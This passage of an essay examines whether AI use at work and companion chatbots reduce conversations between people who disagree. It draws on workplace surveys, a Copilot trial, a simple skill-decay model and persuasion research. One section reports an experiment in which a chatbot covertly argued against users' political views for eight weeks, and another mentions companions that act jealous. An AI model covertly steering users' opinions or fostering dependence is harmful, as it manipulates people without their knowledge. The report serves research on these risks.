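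Work is the main exception. Mutz and Jeffery Mondak found in 2006 that the workplace exposed people to more political disagreement than the family, the neighbourhood or voluntary associations did.

Suppose an accountant walks over to a colleague's desk to ask how to record a refund. They start talking about the cost of childcare, and she learns that this man, whom she likes, opposes the subsidy she depends on. If she asks an AI about the refund instead, she stays at her desk and the conversation about childcare never happens, even though she confides nothing to the AI. Using AI for tasks may therefore prevent more conversations between people who disagree than companion chatbots do.

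Workplaces are less politically mixed than this example suggests. *What Our Workplaces Reveal About Political Division and Why It Matters* (Frawley-Panyard, 2026) describes research that linked the voter registrations and jobs of more than 20 million Americans. Political sorting between workplaces was as strong as sorting by gender. A researcher quoted in Legally Sociable's *Comparing neighborhood partisan segregation to workplace partisan segregation* compared people's colleagues with their 15 nearest neighbours and found only slightly less partisan segregation at work. But colleagues, unlike neighbours, have to talk to each other to get their work done. If AI removes much of that need, colleagues could avoid conversation more easily, as neighbours already can.

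### What happens when workers ask AI

Many workers say they already ask their colleagues fewer questions. FM Magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports on a survey of more than 22,000 employees by MyIQ, a company that offers intelligence tests and cognitive training. Of those who regularly used AI, 74% asked a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague. Spontaneous conversations had become less frequent for 48%. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that 28% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a week in February 2026. If the 74% figure applied to them, about a fifth of American employees would be taking some questions to chatbots instead of colleagues.

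By contrast, Meadowlands Media's *Survey* reports that the design firm Gensler questioned more than 16,400 office workers and found that heavy AI users collaborated more with colleagues. This may be because their jobs involve more collaboration. Gensler designs offices and MyIQ sells mental training, so each company has a commercial interest in its result.

In an experiment reported in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 American knowledge workers to imagine doing various tasks with or without AI, then rate how much they would want a colleague's feedback. Ratings averaged 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale when participants imagined using AI. The largest drop, 0.41 points, was for brainstorming, in which colleagues are especially likely to show how differently they think. The drop for looking up facts was small enough to be due to chance.

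Participants reported their intentions about imaginary tasks, and the researchers recruited only people who often used AI and did not distrust it. A worker who no longer needs a colleague's help with a task may still have lunch with that colleague.

The best evidence on what workers actually do is more reassuring. In the trial reported in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft randomly gave half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms access to Copilot, its AI assistant for office software. Regular users spent 31% less time on email, but their time in meetings did not change. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) found that workers with Copilot still replied to as many email conversations as those without it. However, the trial did not record questions colleagues asked each other in person, and it ended in October 2024, when AI could do much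 less of a colleague's work than it can now.

AI companies may give an early view of what happens when AI can do more. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One said they now took 80–90% of their questions to Claude. About half reported no change in how their teams worked together. By June 2026, the company's head of engineering was describing work with its coding tool as lonely (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*).

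None of these studies recorded whether political conversations disappeared along with the questions. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) gives some reason to expect that they did. People who worked with an AI partner sent more messages than people who worked with each other, but a smaller share of those messages were interpersonal. An office could therefore have more communication but less of the small talk that leads to topics like childcare.

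### A model of fading skill

A simple model shows when AI use would wear down a person's skill at disagreeing. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the quantities in it. Let S stand for the level of the skill. Each month the person loses a share d of it. She gains p for every hour of conversation with people and q for every hour with AI, and each hour with AI removes r hours of human conversation. If she would otherwise talk with people for H hours a month, and she spends A hours with AI, her skill settles at the level where gains equal losses:

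d × S = p × (H − r × A) + q × A

S = [p × H + (q − r × p) × A] ÷ d

AI lowers the skill only if q is smaller than r × p, which means that an hour with AI teaches her less than the human conversation it removes. Suppose that d is 0.1, p is 1 and H is 10, and that AI teaches a fifth as much per hour as people do, so q is 0.2:

| Hours with AI a month | Human hours lost per AI hour (r) | Human hours left | Skill level |
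|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 91 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 9.7 | 103 |

The chatbot teaches equally poorly in the last two rows. It does harm when each hour of use replaces half an hour with other people, and a little good when it replaces only six minutes. Better teaching would also help, since at r = 0.5 the harm disappears once q reaches 0.5.

By the earlier estimate, the average ChatGPT user has one personal conversation with it every 20 weeks. At half an hour each, these conversations take about 0.1 hours a month and lower her skill by a third of a point, even if r is 0.5. A heavy user who sends 24 personal messages a week would spend about five hours a month on such conversations, and her skill would settle near 84.

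Losses could also compound. Someone who has become worse at disagreeing may find people more tiring, turn to AI more often and lose more practice. With r at 0.5, each monthly hour with AI lowers her skill by three points. If each lost point led her to spend another 0.1 hours a month with AI, her skill would settle at about 87 instead of 91. If each lost point added a third of an hour or more, her skill would keep falling until she had no human conversation left to give up.

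Some evidence fits such a loop. In the Character.AI study by Zhang and colleagues, people who began with companionship as their main purpose were using the platform more intensively a year later. But 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey had stopped using it. Folk and Dunn, who followed a broader group for a year, found no significant change in average frequency of use. Use may keep escalating for some people, but it does not for most.

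The values of q and r are still uncertain. The two-week experiment in giving up AI suggests that r is above zero for regular users, though probably small. Practice with the Rehearsal system suggests that q can also be above zero if the chatbot resists. No study has compared an hour of practice with AI to an hour of practice with people.

### Losses for people who don't use AI

The model follows one person at a time, but a conversation needs two, so someone who never uses a chatbot can still lose practice when other people turn to one instead. One senior engineer Anthropic interviewed said it was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, though they now got better answers and learned faster.

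Individual losses of time for conversation can multiply. Suppose everyone in an office is available to talk 20% less of the time, and people meet only by chance. Both people have to be free for a conversation to happen, so contact falls by 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). If people arrange when to meet, they can make their remaining free time coincide, and contact falls by only 20%.

| Who becomes less available | Drop in conversation if people meet by chance | Drop if people rearrange their time | Who loses it |
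|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by 20% | 36% | 20% | Everyone equally |
| Everyone, by 5% | About 10% | 5% | Everyone equally |
| 5% of people, completely | About 10% | 5% | The 5% lose everything, the others 5% or nothing |

People usually arrange to see close friends but run into colleagues by chance. The multiplication therefore applies mostly to the chance conversations in which people meet their political opponents.

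The last two rows have the same totals but would affect a democracy differently. If everyone talks 5% less, nearly every kind of experience still reaches other people, but if 5% of people withdraw completely, nobody hears from them. This matters little if they resemble everyone else. But if most of them are couriers or people caring for a parent at home, other people may not hear about that group's troubles, as in the warehouse example. A national average would barely show the change.

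Trials that change one person's habits miss most of these effects. The typical participant in the Copilot trial had only one close colleague with access to the tool, and *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* suggests that meetings might change if everyone had it. But Dillon and colleagues found few differences between participants who had more close colleagues with access and those who had fewer. The people who gave up AI for two weeks also returned to friends who were still using it, and contact might have risen more if those friends had stopped too.

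Colleagues also influence how people take part in politics. In a second study that Frawley-Panyard describes, employees were more likely to vote if their colleagues regularly voted. If people in an office talk less, such habits, including bad ones, may spread less.

### Fewer people to challenge a norm

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* uses the term "reduced human social influence" for a shift in which AI shapes people's views more and other people shape them less. This shift can affect people who don't use AI, because they talk to friends who do. The paper warns that it could lead to value lock-in, in which a society's values stop changing because people put less pressure on one another to change them. It also suggests that people who hear less about each other's suffering may have less reason to help. The paper does not test these hypotheses.

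Housework is an example of how norms might become locked in. If wives in the 1950s had taken their complaints to a chatbot trained on the magazines of the time instead of to each other, it would probably have told each of them how to organise her cleaning better. The advice might have been kind and useful, but it would have been based on the norm she needed to question, that housework was a wife's job.

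Real chatbots could also have the opposite effect. A woman in a village where nobody questions how couples live can ask a chatbot how they live elsewhere, and may learn for the first time that other arrangements are possible. Companies also retrain their models often, so society's values would freeze only if new models kept learning the old views while people produced fewer new ones. If companies deliberately changed the values in their models, society's values might keep changing, but a few firms would have much more influence over how they changed.

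Relying on a small number of similar models could also make people more alike. If a thousand people ask a thousand friends for advice, the friends' mistakes partly cancel out. If they all ask one model, they may all get the same mistake. Using several models helps only if the models differ. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that asked models from different companies for a metaphor about time. All of them gave one of the same two answers.

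Similar answers do not necessarily produce similar opinions. Agreeable chatbots might push people apart by encouraging each person's own leanings, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests that this effect probably would not simply cancel out the pull towards sameness. Of the experiments described earlier, Conlon and Schwardmann's found some convergence with an ordinary chatbot, while Hewitt and colleagues' found none. Both were far too short to detect a change in norms over a generation.

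### What persuasion studies add

If everyone talks to the same few models, a bias in one of them could push millions of people in the same direction. How much this matters depends on how far a chatbot can change people's views in ordinary use.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots told to persuade with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. AI moved opinions on British policy questions by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary people did, and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had researched the issues and could win bonuses. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In another test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for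 Save the Children.

Much of AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI replied almost instantly with 294. When the researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had studied its methods. Its advantage might shrink in spoken conversation, where it can't present 300 words at once, but the researchers tested only text.

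Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views when they hadn't asked to discuss politics. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used a normal chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

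Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. There was a small effect on a more sensitive three-question scale. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

The covert version had few chances to bring up the policy. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Users whose conversations offered more chances heard more arguments but were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark persuades much less than a full discussion. Users of the covert version also rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, although they used it just as much during the study.

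These results make it less likely that a company could quietly redirect a country's opinions. Political conversations are also rare. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of one week in September 2026, in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude. But a company that shifted the vote by even 1 percentage point in an electorate of 30 million would move 300,000 votes in the direction it chose.

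The experiment is weaker evidence about lock-in. A chatbot needs a suitable moment to mention basic income, but when a woman asks whether she is selfish to want her father at home, almost any answer implies a view of what children and parents owe each other. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by checking whether a chatbot's answers change. This check would detect a new instruction but miss an assumption that all the leading models had shared from the start.

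### Whether the losses would correct themselves

People have worried about earlier technologies too. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam blamed television and other electronic entertainment for perhaps a quarter of the decline in Americans' civic involvement. Benjamin Olken (2009) tested a similar idea in Indonesian villages, where hills gave some places better television and radio reception than others. Villagers with better reception took part in fewer social groups and trusted people less. But their village meetings and the level of corruption in a local road project were much the same as elsewhere.

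Olken's result supports the view that a society can lose a good deal of social life without its formal deliberation getting worse. It gives less reason to expect that people will replace what they lose. The decline Putnam described lasted for decades, so if he was right about television, people did not quickly make up for the loss. The early harm that Kraut's team found from internet use largely faded, but probably in part because people were using the internet to reach each other.

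Television filled hours of most people's days, while the average user's personal conversations with ChatGPT take a few minutes a month. But AI can do some of what friends and colleagues do, such as answer the accountant's question or listen to a complaint about a brother, whereas television only took time away from them.

People's desire for human company could bring them back together. In a SurveyMonkey study, 77% of people wanted more chances to brainstorm with colleagues, according to TechRadar's *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions they previously have asked*. Chow and colleagues cite research in which frequent use of AI at work was associated with loneliness but also increased people's need for company, which led them to help colleagues more. A quarter of the Character.AI users in the follow-up had quit within about a year.

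Wanting company may not be enough, however, because choosing to ask AI also affects other people. When the accountant asks AI to save ten minutes, her colleague misses a conversation he didn't know he might have had. Each worker can make a sensible choice and still help create an office that most of them like less. Many of them would have to change at once to get the old office back, because someone who starts asking colleagues questions alone may just be told to ask AI.

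Employers and designers can change habits for a whole group. In Chow's experiment, people rated their inclination to seek a colleague's help 0.31 points higher when they used AI in a workspace that colleagues could see than when they used it privately. That difference was bigger than the average effect of using AI at all. The researchers also discuss the pitfalls of making all AI use visible, and a worker who fears looking incompetent might then ask neither the AI nor a colleague. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* proposes companions that welcome news of a user's friends instead of acting jealous. Employers have a reason to get their staff talking to each other, since they need them to share what they know, but a company that sells companionship may lose revenue if its users go out more.

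### Which harms people could reverse

Some losses would probably reverse within months. In Santoro and Broockman's study, a single 12-minute conversation was enough to make people warmer towards opponents, though the effect faded in less than three months. Expectations of friends may also recover once people spend less time with an agreeable chatbot, but no trial has tested this.

Skills might take longer to recover. In the model, a skill returns at the same rate at which it fades. With d at 0.1, someone who stops using AI regains half of the lost skill in about seven months. With d at 0.01, this takes nearly six years, but the loss would have built up slowly enough for people to notice and respond. Adults would at least be recovering a skill they once had, while children who grew up with too little practice would have to learn it for the first time, and there is limited evidence on how well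 they could do so later.

Networks of people are harder to rebuild than individual habits. If colleagues go years without asking a senior engineer questions, her knowledge leaves with her when she retires. A group that used to eat lunch together won't re-form just because one person misses it. If nobody hears people's objections to a bad law for ten years, a parliament can still amend the law, but it can't compensate them for the years they lived under it.

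Value lock-in would be the hardest of these harms to reverse, because people would have to notice that a norm was wrong when little around them challenged it. It is also the most remote, because most people still talk mainly to other people, any of whom can tell them that a widely accepted norm is unfair.
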